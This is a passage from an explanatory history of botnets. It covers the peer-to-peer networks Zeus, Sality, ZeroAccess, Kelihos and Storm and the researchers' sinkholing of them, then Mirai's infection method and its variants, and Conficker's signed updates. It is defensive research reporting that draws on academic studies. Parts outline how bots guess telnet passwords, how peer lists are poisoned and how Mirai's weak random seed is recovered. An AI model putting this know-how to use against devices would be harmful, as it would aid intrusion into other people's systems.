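Other operators had already dropped the central server. Nugache, which appeared in 2006 and stole passwords, moved from chat channels to a peer-to-peer network and was one of the first botnets to sign its commands. Storm followed with its own peer-to-peer network in January 2007. Four peer-to-peer families, Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess and Kelihos, were still active in November 2012 and made up eleven botnets. Rossow and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare how well such networks withstand attack.

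The model treats a botnet as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of bots and E is the set of links between them. A link (u, v) means that bot u has bot v on its list of neighbours, called its peer list. Links run one way because v can be on u's peer list without u being on v's. A bot's in-degree is the number of links that point to it, which measures its popularity and so its influence on how commands spread.

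V contains three kinds of bots. Routable bots accept connections from other bots. Non-routable bots are behind a home router or firewall and can only start connections. Unreachable bots are offline, though other bots still list them.

In a botnet of five infected computers, A and B are routable and list each other as peers. C, D and E are behind home routers, so the other computers can't connect to them and don't list them. C lists A and B, D lists B, and E lists A.

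A researcher can try to count these bots with a crawler, a program that requests one bot's peer list, then requests the list of each bot on it, and so on. Starting from A, the crawler finds only B, so it reports two bots instead of five. The researcher can instead add a sensor to the network, a machine that poses as a peer and waits for bots to contact it. C, D and E ask A and B for new neighbours from time to time, so once A and B list the sensor S, they pass on its address. All five bots soon contact S.

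### Counting eleven botnets

Rossow and colleagues crawled all eleven botnets for 24 hours in November 2012. They had put sensors into seven of them three weeks earlier, to give the bots time to learn the sensors' addresses. The table gives the number of internet addresses that each method found, with the separate networks of each ZeroAccess version added together.

| Botnet | Found by crawler | Seen by sensor |
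|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (four networks) | 1,154,329 | 1,403,749 |
| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 1 (three networks) | 47,601 | no sensor |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,017 | no sensor |

The crawlers found less than 3 percent of the Sality addresses that the sensors detected, because Sality bots list only routable neighbours and give out one at random per request. Size estimates based on crawling alone can therefore be far too low. ZeroAccess bots add any address to their lists without checking it, so the crawlers found most of the network, but also many bogus addresses. Between a fifth and almost half of the ZeroAccess addresses that the crawlers collected never contacted the sensors.

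Rossow and colleagues called their combined figures reasonable lower bounds, but counting IP addresses overstates the number of machines, as it had for Torpig. Zeus bots carry a permanent identifier, so the researchers could measure the overcount for that botnet. The sensor saw 193,495 addresses that day but only about 140,000 identifiers, an excess of 38 percent. Sality and ZeroAccess bots did not normally share identifiers, so the overcount for those botnets is unknown. The Zeus population also changed constantly, with up to 25,000 new infections a day.

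### Cutting the links

An outsider who can add a false peer can usually also corrupt the bots' peer lists, which is called poisoning. The attacker can use poisoning in two ways.

The first attack is partition, which removes links until the network splits into pieces. In the five-computer network, suppose A and B lose each other's addresses and C loses B's. An order the operator gives A now reaches C and E, but not B and D. The second is sinkholing, which is complete when each live bot has at least one sinkhole's address and no other routable bot's. All five computers then contact the attacker's server, S, so the peer-to-peer network has become a centralized one.

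Rossow and colleagues preferred sinkholing. A sinkhole records which machines are infected, so internet providers can warn the owners. It also lets the defender change tactics later. Partition cannot be undone, because it cuts the defender off from the bots as well. Its one advantage is that it leaves no conspicuous server for the operators to attack. The researchers tested isolation only on single bots. Routable bots soon recovered, because other bots still listed them and sent them details of new neighbours. Non-routable bots could not recover unless the malware had a backup channel.

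The design of two botnets, Sality and Zeus, made sinkholing difficult. A Sality bot uses reputation scores to decide which neighbours to recommend and which to overwrite. Researchers earned high scores for their sinkholes by following Sality's protocol exactly, and the bots passed the sinkholes' addresses on. But the bots also kept their old, trusted neighbours, so they could still receive the operator's commands. The researchers found one flaw that let them spoil the entries for trusted neighbours, but it worked only on routable bots.

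Zeus was easier to infiltrate, because its bots did not check that a message came from the neighbour whose identifier it carried. But they blocked any address that contacted them too often. A crawler or sinkhole has to contact many bots repeatedly, so the researchers had to slow down, while the bots kept exchanging peer lists and repairing the damage. The sinkhole also had to implement the full Zeus protocol, since bots dropped neighbours that failed to respond. Zeus bots could also fall back on a list of generated domain names, so an attack on the peers alone would work only until the bots switched to those domains.

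Sality had no backup channel, but the researchers did not think this made it safe to attack. Sality was mainly used to install other malware, and its operators could have used any program it had already installed to repair the network.

### Storm, Waledac and Kelihos

Storm was the easiest of these botnets to take over because its bots accepted commands from outsiders. Its first version shared Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, with ordinary users. At set times, each bot calculated where in the network the next command would appear and looked there. Thorsten Holz and other researchers showed that outsiders could make the same calculation, put their own machines in those places and keep the bots from finding their control servers. In December 2008, another group demonstrated at a hackers' congress in Berlin that it could run programs on Storm's bots.

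Both groups were researchers, and they gained proof that it could be done. Storm's operators may have already been moving on. That same month a new spam botnet, Waledac, appeared. Researchers assume it was Storm's successor, and it did not sign its commands either. A research team attacked Waledac in 2009, and Rossow and colleagues count this as the first successful attack on a peer-to-peer botnet whose bots pass information to their neighbours instead of looking it up in a shared index.

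Waledac's presumed successor, Kelihos, appeared in late 2010 and did sign its commands, but left its peer lists unprotected. A Kelihos bot gave priority to the neighbours whose addresses it had received most recently, and it accepted new lists that replaced its old one. Attackers had to poison only the routable bots, which then spread the false entries to the rest. Researchers at Kaspersky sinkholed the first version in September 2011, and the second was sinkholed in March 2012. Kelihos bots also had a backup, a domain name that led to other infected machines, but they used it only if no neighbour answered, so they never tried it while the sinkhole kept answering.

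A third version was running in November 2012, with effectively the same protocol and architecture as the first two. Rossow and colleagues judged that the same attack would work again. They also said defenders had to continue their efforts because the operators often changed the encryption and details of the protocol.

The same people are presumed to have run Storm, Waledac and Kelihos. If they did, they lost or abandoned four botnets in about four years, counting two versions of Kelihos, and stayed in business by rebuilding each time with newly infected machines.

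### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess had the most bots and one of the weakest defences. Each bot kept the 256 neighbours with the most recent timestamps, and version 2 accepted neighbour lists it had not requested. Rossow and colleagues' prototype could overwrite a bot's whole list in either version, but ZeroAccess bots announced live neighbours so often that new entries replaced the false ones within seconds. An attacker would have had to flood the network with announcements until the false entries reached bots behind home routers, where fresh announcements could not easily displace them.

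Rossow and colleagues expected a sustained attack on ZeroAccess to succeed but did not carry one out, so its operators had lost nothing by the time of the study. ZeroAccess started in mid-2009 and was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets. The researchers took its long life as evidence that a botnet can survive for years without being resilient, as long as nobody attacks it.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

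GameOver Zeus had survived several takeover attempts, and its operators had used it to steal more than $100 million from banks, businesses and consumers. At the end of May 2014, an international group of investigators and security researchers began another attempt. One of two anonymous planners interviewed by Krebs on Security (2014) insisted that the operation was a takeover rather than a takedown.

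The attackers had to deal with GameOver's three layers together. Ordinary bots passed messages among themselves. Above them, the operators had promoted a few of the more reliable bots to proxies, which relayed commands down and stolen data up. The lowest layer was a set of generated domain names with six endings, including Russia's .ru. The first takeover attempt had failed because the attackers did not know about the proxies, through which the bots could still reach their operators.

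This time they rewrote lists on both the peer and the proxy layer to redirect traffic to themselves, and they persuaded the domain registries, including the Russian one, to cooperate on the generated domain names. They would not say which flaws they had used, because the operators could still, in theory, regain control. One of them, who had spent two and a half years studying the botnet, said the operators had hardened it after every attack but had sometimes overreacted and added features that the attackers could later use against them.

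GameOver's operators unexpectedly did not fight back. Heimdal, a Danish security company, reported that new infections had dropped to zero. Spam from Cutwail, the botnet that spread GameOver, had almost stopped. But those attacking the botnet admitted that they could not see the whole network. They inferred that they controlled it because they saw no change over time.

On 10 July, about six weeks after the takedown, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that the security company Malcovery had found a new GameOver variant. It contained no peer-to-peer code, so the design that researchers had spent years studying was gone. The variant hid its servers behind a changing set of infected computers, a technique called fast-flux, and kept a set of generated domain names in reserve. Whoever released it had not recovered the old bots and had to infect computers afresh.

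### What signed commands stopped

A reader asked under the Krebs interview why the new controllers did not order the bots to remove the malware. One reply said this would be illegal in most countries. A commenter posting as MalwareTech answered that the law was not the obstacle. The attackers controlled the infrastructure but not the bots, he wrote, because only the operator had the key that signs commands.

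In the published cases, outsiders could have directed the bots of Torpig and Storm, which did not sign their commands. Kelihos and Zeus did sign theirs, and outsiders changed which machines the bots contacted but were never shown to change what the bots did. An operator can sign a command once and let the bots pass it on, but a peer list changes constantly as machines join and leave. The bots accepted new addresses from anyone, because having somebody vouch for each new peer would have brought back the central authority that the operators were trying to avoid.

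Signing protects the commands sent to bots, but not the stolen data the bots send back. GameOver's proxies carried that data in encrypted form. The people who redirected the proxies' traffic told Krebs that the operators had sometimes been looking for companies' proprietary information, but did not explain how they knew. A thief who redirected the traffic the same way and could decrypt the data would be able to profit from the botnet without sending it any commands.

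A weak signature may not keep a determined attacker out either. The first version of ZeroAccess signed its commands with a 512-bit key, and mathematicians had factored a number of that length in 1999. Version 3 of Sality had a critical flaw in the way it downloaded files, which version 4 fixed. The sensors saw more than nine times as many addresses in version 3's network as in version 4's. Rossow and colleagues also raised the possibility that police could seize the equipment on which an operator signs commands and use it to sign commands telling the bots to clean themselves up.

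An operator whose botnet has been sinkholed still has the key, so Rossow and colleagues treated the backup channels as part of any attack. The GameOver attackers kept quiet about their methods for the same reason.

### Did criminals do it too?

Researchers, security companies and investigators carried out all of these attacks. Neither Rossow and colleagues nor Krebs's two sources described a criminal gang taking over a peer-to-peer botnet, but this is weak evidence that none did. Criminals have good reason to keep quiet about a takeover that researchers would publish, and the victims would notice no difference.

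Criminals had the opportunity to take over rivals' botnets. At the end of 2008, a demonstration in Berlin publicly showed that Storm's bots would run anyone's program. Stone-Gross and colleagues treated theft by other groups as an ordinary risk of domain generation. They listed two things an operator must do to keep a botnet, and one was to stop rivals from registering a domain that the bots would try before the operator's own.

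The closest thing to a case involves an ordinary Zeus botnet with central servers. Krebs on Security (2010) described a network of about 100,000 machines that had received a command built into Zeus to make Windows unusable. All of them stopped working, so the thieves lost access along with the owners. Krebs wrote that the order had come from the botnet's "overlords (or enemies)". If enemies sent it, they had taken over the botnet and used that control once, to disable the machines.

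## From 2016: Mirai's published code and the competition for home devices

Paras Jha, a college student, and Josiah White ran ProTraf Solutions, a company that sold Minecraft game servers protection from floods of junk traffic. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, ProTraf also launched the floods. In 2016 the two brought in a third partner, Dalton Norman, to help build and run a botnet for these attacks, which they named Mirai, Japanese for "the future". It ran on home routers, video recorders and security cameras, many of which still had the password the manufacturer had set on every unit.

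Researchers could count the devices infected with Mirai, because each one searches the internet at random for further victims and some of those searches reach addresses that researchers monitor. They therefore know much more about how often these devices passed from one criminal to another than about how many Windows computers SpyEye took from Zeus, which nobody counted.

### How Mirai took a device and lost it

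Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study, worked out the method from Mirai's source code and from more than a thousand captured samples:

1. A bot picks random internet addresses and tries to connect to telnet, an old service for logging in to a device from a distance. Telnet normally answers on port 23, one of a device's numbered entrances. Mirai tries port 2323 about one time in ten, because some network operators move telnet there.
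2. If telnet answers, the bot tries ten pairs of username and password, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. When a pair works, the bot sends the device's address and the working login to the operator's report server.
4. Another of the operator's programs, the loader, logs in with that password, finds out what kind of processor the device has and installs a version of Mirai to match.

Mirai then deletes its own file and runs only in the device's memory, under a random name. It kills the programs that provide telnet and SSH, another remote login service, so that nobody else can get in the same way. It also looks for other malware, including other copies of Mirai and the older families Qbot and .anime, and ends their processes. Antonakakis and colleagues found the aggressive version of this routine in a sample from 29 September 2016. The code became public the next day, so everyone who downloaded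 it got a program that could kill rival malware.

Deleting the file makes Mirai harder to find, but it also means that Mirai does not survive a restart. When the owner unplugs the router, the malware is cleared from memory, and telnet starts again with the same password. The Windows worms Bagle and Netsky had to find and delete each other's registry entries because those entries restarted the worms after every reboot. A restarted Mirai device has no malware left to delete, so the first attacker to log in can take it over.

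### From one address to 600,000 devices

Antonakakis and colleagues followed Mirai's growth with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive is either stray or from someone searching. Mirai's searches were easy to identify because of the sequence number that opens every internet connection. This number is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was contacting. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion such matches in seven months, when chance would have produced about 86.

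These packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but, as with Torpig, that figure greatly overstates the number of devices. The researchers instead counted the addresses that were searching at the start of each hour, which never numbered much above 600,000.

The first search came from a single address at a hosting company on 1 August 2016 and lasted about two hours. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes later. In its first minute 834 devices were searching. About 11,000 were infected after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The number doubled roughly every 75 minutes at first, more slowly than the older Windows worms Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which doubled every nine. Antonakakis and colleagues suggested that weak devices, a short password list or a bottleneck at the loader might explain the difference.

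Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The peak, often quoted as the size of "the Mirai botnet", includes devices controlled by several operators. By then the code had been public for two months, and every copy produced the same telltale packets.

The November jump happened because some variants began, on 26 November, to exploit a flaw in the service that telephone companies use to configure their customers' routers. The attack disrupted 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The company soon patched its routers, and within two weeks the European networks that had suddenly risen among the worst affected had dropped back. The later decline was also concentrated in particular networks. Telefónica Colombia, which had hosted more Mirai bots than any other network, lost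 98.5 percent of them between September and February. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some network operators had acted against Mirai. Competition between botnets could not explain the decline, since a device that passes from one copy of Mirai to another stays in the count.

### What the release did to the original botnet

On 30 September 2016 someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hack Forums, a website popular with amateur hackers. The FBI later identified Anna-senpai as Jha. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies*, explains that the creators wanted to flood the internet with imitators to make themselves harder for investigators to identify. Gordon had reported a similar theory about the 2004 Bagle variant that left its source code on every victim's computer. All three of Mirai's creators later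 pleaded guilty.

Antonakakis and colleagues traced who was running the copies. They extracted 67 control domains from the samples, looked up the servers those domains had pointed to, then looked up other domains that had pointed to the same servers, and so on. This produced 33 groups that shared no domains or servers. Each group probably had a different operator, though one person could have run several separately. The researchers compared the groups' sizes by counting how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up each group's domains.

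By this measure, the original botnet led in late September and early October, but two newer groups had overtaken it by the middle of October. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, which ran the name lookups for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites, and made those sites unreachable for much of the day. Mirai's creators therefore lost their lead about two weeks after publishing the code. The measure uses lookups from one country, where Mirai was not especially common, so it shows the order of events better than the botnets' true sizes.

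The operators also attacked each other's servers. Mirai floods targeted 47 of the 484 addresses that had served as Mirai control servers. A flood could cut a rival's bots off from their operator. This did not give the attacker control of them, but anyone could take over a bot that restarted in the meantime.

The operators also used domains that had expired under previous owners and been registered again. These made up at least 17 percent of their domains and gave them the benefit of an old name's good reputation.

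### How to see a device change hands

In early 2018 Griffioen and his supervisor, Christian Doerr, at Delft University of Technology, set out to measure how often devices went from one copy of Mirai to another. They published the study in 2020, and Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022), reprints it. For six weeks they ran 7,500 honeypots, decoys that simulated home devices, let attackers log in and recorded what they typed. The honeypots used eight ranges of addresses belonging to home internet providers, a cloud company and an enterprise.

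Researchers needed to know which variant each attacker was running, and they could tell from the way Mirai checks a password. A bot sends a username and password, then a series of commands, without waiting to see whether the login worked. The last command asks BusyBox, a set of basic tools found on most small Linux devices, to run a program called MIRAI. No such program exists, so a device that has let the bot in returns "MIRAI: applet not found". This reply confirms that the password was right and that BusyBox is installed. People who copied the code usually replaced the word MIRAI with their own name, such as MIORI, JOSHO or MASUTA, and their bots sent this name to every honeypot they tried.

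The researchers also needed to know when each infection began, which they worked out from a mistake in how Mirai generates random numbers. Mirai starts the generator from the current time in seconds, two numbers that the system assigns to running programs, and a reading of the processor clock. In principle, these inputs give 94 bits of unpredictability, too many to guess. But Mirai reads the clock just after it starts, so the reading can take only two values. The time can be narrowed down to the day before the first packet arrived, and Mirai combines the two program numbers into one 15-bit number. That leaves about 32 bits. A computer can find the starting value in about a tenth of a second by trying every possibility and comparing the results with the packets the researchers received. The starting value contains the time at which the malware began to run.

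Each bot also chose one source port and one window size, two fields in every packet it sent, and kept them until the infection ended. When packets from an address stopped and then resumed with a different combination, Griffioen and Doerr could tell that the device had restarted, how long it had been uninfected and which variant had infected it next.

### What the honeypots recorded

The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses that matched the Mirai fingerprint. The variants had 39 names. MIORI was the most common, on 75,249 devices, followed by the original name, MIRAI, on 62,235, and JOSHO, on 23,487. Only ten names appeared on more than 2,000 devices.

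On an average day about 27,200 devices became infected and 26,800 became clean, so the total hardly changed. Of the new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that had been infected before. Mirai had been scanning the whole internet at random for well over a year, and few vulnerable devices remained undiscovered, so to grow, a botnet had to infect devices that others had held.

But most devices did not move between variants. About 175,000 had only one variant during the study, while 28,000, about one in seven, changed variant at least once. When a device restarted, the same variant usually reinfected it, after 1.5 hours on average. The average for all reinfections was 33 hours, but a minority of devices that stayed clean for days raised that figure, since the standard deviation was more than four days.

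The likely reason is that the operator already has the password. Bots report every successful login to a server, so the operator can keep a list and log back in, while a rival has to find the device again by chance and guess its password. Bots also contact their control server regularly, so an operator could notice when one goes silent and reinfect it at once. Griffioen and Doerr thought some operators did this but could not prove it from the outside.

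An oversight in Mirai's original code let rivals infect a device without waiting for it to restart. Mirai searches for telnet on ports 23 and 2323 but closes only port 23. A device with telnet on 2323 therefore stays open after infection, and 8.9 percent of infected devices had two or more variants running at once. MIORI was on 5,680 of these devices and JOSHO on 3,726. MASUTA and SORA never shared a device with a rival while they were running, though at the general rate several hundred of their roughly 10,000 devices would have been shared, so their developers had evidently corrected the mistake. A small number of MASUTA's bots searched only port 2323, where they would have found devices that other variants had infected and left open.

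The counts of changes could be too low or too high. A name identifies a program, not its owner, so the 28,000 do not include devices that went from one person's copy of MIRAI to another's. Seven percent of the devices reporting the name MIRAI had a modified list of addresses to avoid, so more than one version was running under that name, perhaps for more than one owner. The study also identified devices by their internet address, so if a provider gave an infected router's old address to a neighbour's router with a different infection, this could look like one device changing hands.

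### Why some variants held on

A large botnet has more bots searching, so it should find a restarted device sooner. Griffioen and Doerr found this pattern, with a correlation of −0.5 between a variant's size and the time it took to gain devices. The thesis says that size therefore explains half of the difference between variants. However, a correlation of −0.5 normally accounts for about a quarter of the variation (the square of 0.5), so much of the difference depended on other factors.

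How long an operator kept a device depended partly on whether the malware worked properly on it. In one provider's network, MIORI stayed on a device for an average of 106 minutes before the device restarted, and MASUTA for 32 minutes. Hajime, another variant, lasted nine times as long as the average for that network. The restarts happened at different times, so a power cut or a coordinated clean-up could not explain them. The researchers concluded that some variants were crashing the devices they infected. When that happens, the operator loses the device and anyone can infect it again.

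A variant could also gain devices by carrying logins that no rival had. AKUMA had 17 that appeared in no other variant. One opened a mobile router especially popular in Japan, and its infections were concentrated there. MASUTA had only one login of its own, the factory default for an old video recorder. After adding it, MASUTA grew from 810 devices in Vietnam to 3,455 in one day.

A new password gave a variant an advantage only until another variant copied it. Bots reveal their passwords to every device they try to log in to, so anyone running a honeypot can collect them. Griffioen and Doerr traced which variant had used each password first and which ones adopted it later. Smaller variants copied more passwords than they found themselves, while MIORI and MIRAI relied mostly on their own. The large variants copied only from other large ones.

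New features did not guarantee success either. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the botnet behind the Dyn attack had the highest peak of any group in their lookup data, though its code showed no visible changes. Another group kept adding passwords and ranked 19th out of 33. Speed may have mattered more than ingenuity in late 2016, when many vulnerable devices were still uninfected, but by 2018 most had been found.

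### Could Mirai spread without its operator?

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the number of new infections that each infection causes. An outbreak dies out if it stays below one. Griffioen and Doerr measured 1.0033 for Mirai and its relatives together, just enough to keep the number of infections steady. Their 2020 paper, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, describes as its most surprising finding that these botnets would die out without continuous pushes from their operators.

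A Mirai bot finds a device and guesses its password, and then a loader installs the malware from a server that the operator rents. Loaders were easy to recognise at the honeypots because they always gave the correct password at the first attempt. Almost all variants used a few central loading servers, and the ones the researchers identified stayed in use for the whole study. Only two variants had the bots infect new devices themselves.

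If the operator of an ordinary Mirai botnet disappears and stops paying for the servers, the bots keep searching for devices and guessing passwords, but their reports reach nobody and no new device becomes infected. Routers in the study stayed infected for 12 hours on average, so most of that botnet would be gone in a few days, and other operators would pick up the devices as they restarted. Mirai has often been called a worm, but it behaves like one only while someone is running it. Without an operator, it loses its bots much faster than the PlugX worm, which copied itself to USB sticks and survived a reboot.

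### Hajime and Mozi

*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) found almost none of this competition when it compared Hajime with Mozi, another botnet of home devices. Both build on Mirai's method of guessing telnet passwords, but they are peer-to-peer, so the researchers could crawl them. From July 2022 to February 2023, they checked known bots once a minute and looked for new ones every five minutes.

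Hajime and Mozi were about the same size, averaging 14,303 and 17,125 bots a day. Over the eight months the crawlers recorded 881,616 addresses for Hajime and 919,518 for Mozi, again far more than there were bots. The researchers put the overlap between the two sets of addresses at 0.8 percent overall and below 0.5 percent on an average day.

An address that appears in both sets may not be a single device that both botnets infected. Many internet providers put several customers behind one public address, so the crawlers could have seen one household's camera with Hajime and a neighbour's router with Mozi. Böck and colleagues used the order of infections to tell these cases apart. If an address showed Hajime, then Mozi, then Hajime again, they assumed two devices, because each botnet closes the entry points it knows, so the two should not be able to share a device. They counted a possible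 takeover if one botnet disappeared from an address, the other appeared within six hours, and the two were never active together. Of 16,221 addresses with both infections, 611 (about 3.8 percent) met this test. That is two or three a day, which the researchers thought was probably too many, since a provider reassigning an address would produce the same pattern.

Böck and colleagues concluded that Hajime and Mozi did not compete for devices, and attributed this to the different ways the two break in. Hajime had ten ways into a device and Mozi fifteen, but they shared only four, including guessing telnet passwords. The flaws they exploited had been public for years, so either botnet's author could have copied the other's methods. The researchers speculated that both had avoided doing so to have devices to themselves.

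The researchers tested the explanation against data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Shodan had information on about half of the Hajime addresses they checked, but only 14 percent of the Mozi addresses. Of the Hajime addresses with information, 4,631 matched MikroTik, a brand of router that Hajime could enter through a flaw Mozi did not use. The researchers called the result supportive but not conclusive. The geography also fits, since China, Russia, India and Greece had 93 percent of Mozi's bots, whereas Hajime was spread much more widely.

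Mozi's ability to survive a restart may also have mattered. It copies itself into the folders from which a device starts its programs. Hajime and the original Mirai do not. Most of the changes Griffioen and Doerr saw happened in the interval after a restart, when the device was free. Most Mozi devices had no such interval. Böck and colleagues suggest this as one reason Shodan could see so few of them, and a rival botnet would have had the same difficulty.

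The 2018 study and the 2023 study are therefore compatible. Griffioen and Doerr observed 39 variants, nearly all guessing passwords on the same devices, which lost the infection at every restart. Böck and colleagues observed two botnets that mostly infected devices in different ways, one of which survived restarts. Neither botnet was being actively expanded by then, since Hajime had received no update since 2018 and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021. The crawlers also tracked only Hajime and Mozi, so if Hajime lost a camera to one of the many other copies of Mirai, they recorded that the bot had gone but not who had taken the camera. The evidence that these two did not compete is good, but it does not show that home devices in general were no longer contested.

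### Two botnets and 10,000 devices

An example with invented numbers shows the importance of devices that only one botnet can enter. Suppose there are 10,000 vulnerable devices, 6,000 held by botnet A and 4,000 by botnet B, and all the bots search at the same speed. One day 1,000 of the devices restart and lose their malware, 600 from A and 400 from B.

If both botnets can enter every device, A does 60 percent of the searching and on average finds 600 of the 1,000 restarted devices first. That is as many as it lost, so it stays at 6,000. Of those 600, 360 had been its own and 240 had been B's, while B takes 240 from A. Nearly half of the restarted devices change hands, but neither botnet grows.

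Now suppose that A knows a password that opens one device in ten and B does not. Of the 1,000 restarted devices, 100 are ones only A can infect. The other 900 are open to both, and A expects to find 60 percent of them, or 540. Having lost 600 devices and gained 640, A grows to 6,040 and B shrinks to 3,960.

B has no devices that are safe from A, so it loses 1 percent of its remaining bots each day and halves in 69 days. If B then finds a password of its own that opens a different tenth of the devices, it starts to grow at once, and the two botnets move towards holding half each. In general, if A alone can enter a share p of all devices and B alone a share q, A's share of the total moves towards p / (p + q), whatever its starting size. In this simple model, being large protects a botnet from losing ground in the short term, but its long-run share depends only on the devices that each botnet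 alone can enter. MASUTA's day in Vietnam shows why an operator would look for such devices.

Real operators keep more of their devices than this because they have a list of passwords that worked. If each botnet recovers half of its restarted devices before anyone else finds them, only 240 of the 1,000 change hands instead of 480, and each botnet's size again stays the same. If no device can be entered by both botnets, none change hands. Griffioen and Doerr's variants fell between these two cases, and Hajime and Mozi were close to the second.

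### Ten years of reuse

Mirai's code is still in use almost ten years after the botnet it was written for ended. Censys lists Satori, Okiru, Masuta and Reaper among its descendants. Two more recent descendants, Aisuru and Kimwolf, launched record-breaking floods in late 2025. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Censys, Mirai traffic was the third most common type of network flood in the first quarter of 2025.

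Botnets still have many devices to compete for. In July 2026 Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Chip makers include Boa in the software kits they give to router and camera manufacturers, who build on the kits without updating them, and the person who buys the camera cannot replace Boa. Censys also found 117,000 login pages for fibre-optic home routers open to the internet.

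People who reuse the code have become more selective about which parts they take. Evooo1Bot, which Yi Ping (Cara) Lin of the security company Fortinet described in August 2026, uses Mirai's flooding code, but much of the rest is new. It has an encrypted command channel with 28 commands, a tool that captures passwords and a set of flaws it exploits to break in. The ten flaws Poireault lists were published between 2007 and 2025 and affect office telephone systems and industrial equipment as well as home routers. Lin thought the most important addition was a relay that turns the infected device into a proxy, so the operator's traffic appears to come from the victim's connection and can reach other machines on the victim's network.

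A relay like this is useful on its own for as long as it stays up, whereas a flood needs thousands of bots for a few minutes and is little affected if some are lost to a restart or a rival. A rival killing the process is therefore a bigger setback for someone using the relay to explore a company's network. The capabilities described in Poireault's article do not include removing other malware, though.

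In practice, no one owns the code any more. Jha and his partners could not have withdrawn it in October 2016, and their convictions had no effect on the people who were using it by then. But a standard copy of Mirai can't do anything until someone chooses the passwords, rents the loading server and registers the control domain, and that person owns the resulting botnet. All the break-in attempts that Fortinet connected with Evooo1Bot fetched the malware from a single server, which suggests one operator was behind them.

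## Worms that ran on after their operators left, from Conficker to Mozi

An ordinary Mirai botnet loses its devices within days if nobody rents its loading server. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, could spread without an operator because each infected computer passed the worm directly to its next victims, so it needed no loading server. The operators sent their last known update in April 2009, and more than five years later nearly a million machines were still infected.

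Conficker got into computers through a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers. Microsoft had published a patch on 23 October 2008, but a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). A second version, Conficker B, released on 29 December 2008, also spread on USB sticks and through shared network folders, where it tried more than 240 common passwords.

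Conficker also kept other malware out by applying an in-memory patch to the flaw it exploited, which left an opening only for further copies of itself. In *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran reported that Conficker had infected nearly every Windows 2000 and XP decoy computer they had put on the internet, and that traffic from an older family, rbot, had largely disappeared from their records.

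### How a bot checked an update

Conficker's first version, A, used domain generation to find its operators. Every day each bot computed the same 250 names from the date, which it read from a large website such as Google's or Yahoo's so that a wrong clock would not matter. The operators needed to register only one of the names and put a new program there. The bots then had to establish who had made the program. Porras and colleagues worked out the procedure from the code:

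1. The operators compute a hash, M, of the program. It is 512 bits long.
2. They encrypt the program, using M as the password.
3. They sign M with their secret key, d, which gives S = Mᵈ mod N, and attach S to the encrypted program.
4. The bot computes M = Sᵉ mod N from the public numbers e and N in its own code, decrypts the program with M, and hashes the result. It runs the program only if the hash equals M.

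With the toy key used earlier (N = 33, e = 3, d = 7), a program whose hash is 4 has the signature 16. Suppose a rival registers one of the day's domain names and offers a program whose hash is 5. If he attaches the old signature, the bot decrypts his program with the wrong password, gets gibberish, and throws it away. He needs the signature 14, but he can't compute it without d. N was 1,024 bits long in Conficker A, and the operators raised it to about 4,096 bits in version B, twice the length used in Zeus.

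A rival could therefore buy a Conficker domain and receive connections from hundreds of thousands of infected machines, but could not control them. Porras and colleagues bought some of the domains, and machines running version A contacted their server from about 500,000 IP addresses a day. Police and security companies could not control the machines either, so they had to remove the worm from each one separately. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, published one tool that stopped Conficker in memory and another that prevented reinfection.

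Conficker left an opening for copies of itself that may have been a weak point. In versions A and B, an infected machine that received an attack containing Conficker's own exploit code fetched the file named in that code and loaded it. Porras and colleagues describe a signature check on programs that arrived through the domain names, but none on this route. Someone who imitated the exploit code might have been able to load other software, though only on one machine at a time. Porras and colleagues do not report anyone trying it. In a revised version of B, which they received on 16 February 2009, the same opening accepted programs from any address but checked their signatures first.

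### The fight over the domain names

In late January 2009 Microsoft, the domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group. Every day they registered or blocked all the domain names the worm would try to contact, which they had computed in advance. But Asghari and colleagues report that the group's small errors on two occasions in March let the operators reach part of the botnet and install a new version, C. SRI International estimated that version C began spreading on the evening of 4 March, California time.

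Version C generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred endings, and it could also receive new programs through a second channel. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*, found that C bots searched the internet for one another and compared the version numbers of the latest program each had received. The bot with the older program received a copy of the newer one, checked its signature, and offered it to the next bot it met, so the operators needed to give a new program to only a few machines. The signatures on this channel used a separate pair of keys.

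The Working Group could block domain names, but defenders had no comparable way to interfere with the peer network. In September 2009 Porras and colleagues knew of no machine running version A that had been able to upgrade, so the operators had probably lost those machines permanently, but they could still reach the ones running version C at any time.

### The last update

On 9 April 2009 machines infected with Conficker C received a new variant that included fake antivirus software, priced at $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought the software, according to Asghari and colleagues, who think Conficker's operators were probably paid for each installation. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the $72 million business behind the software.

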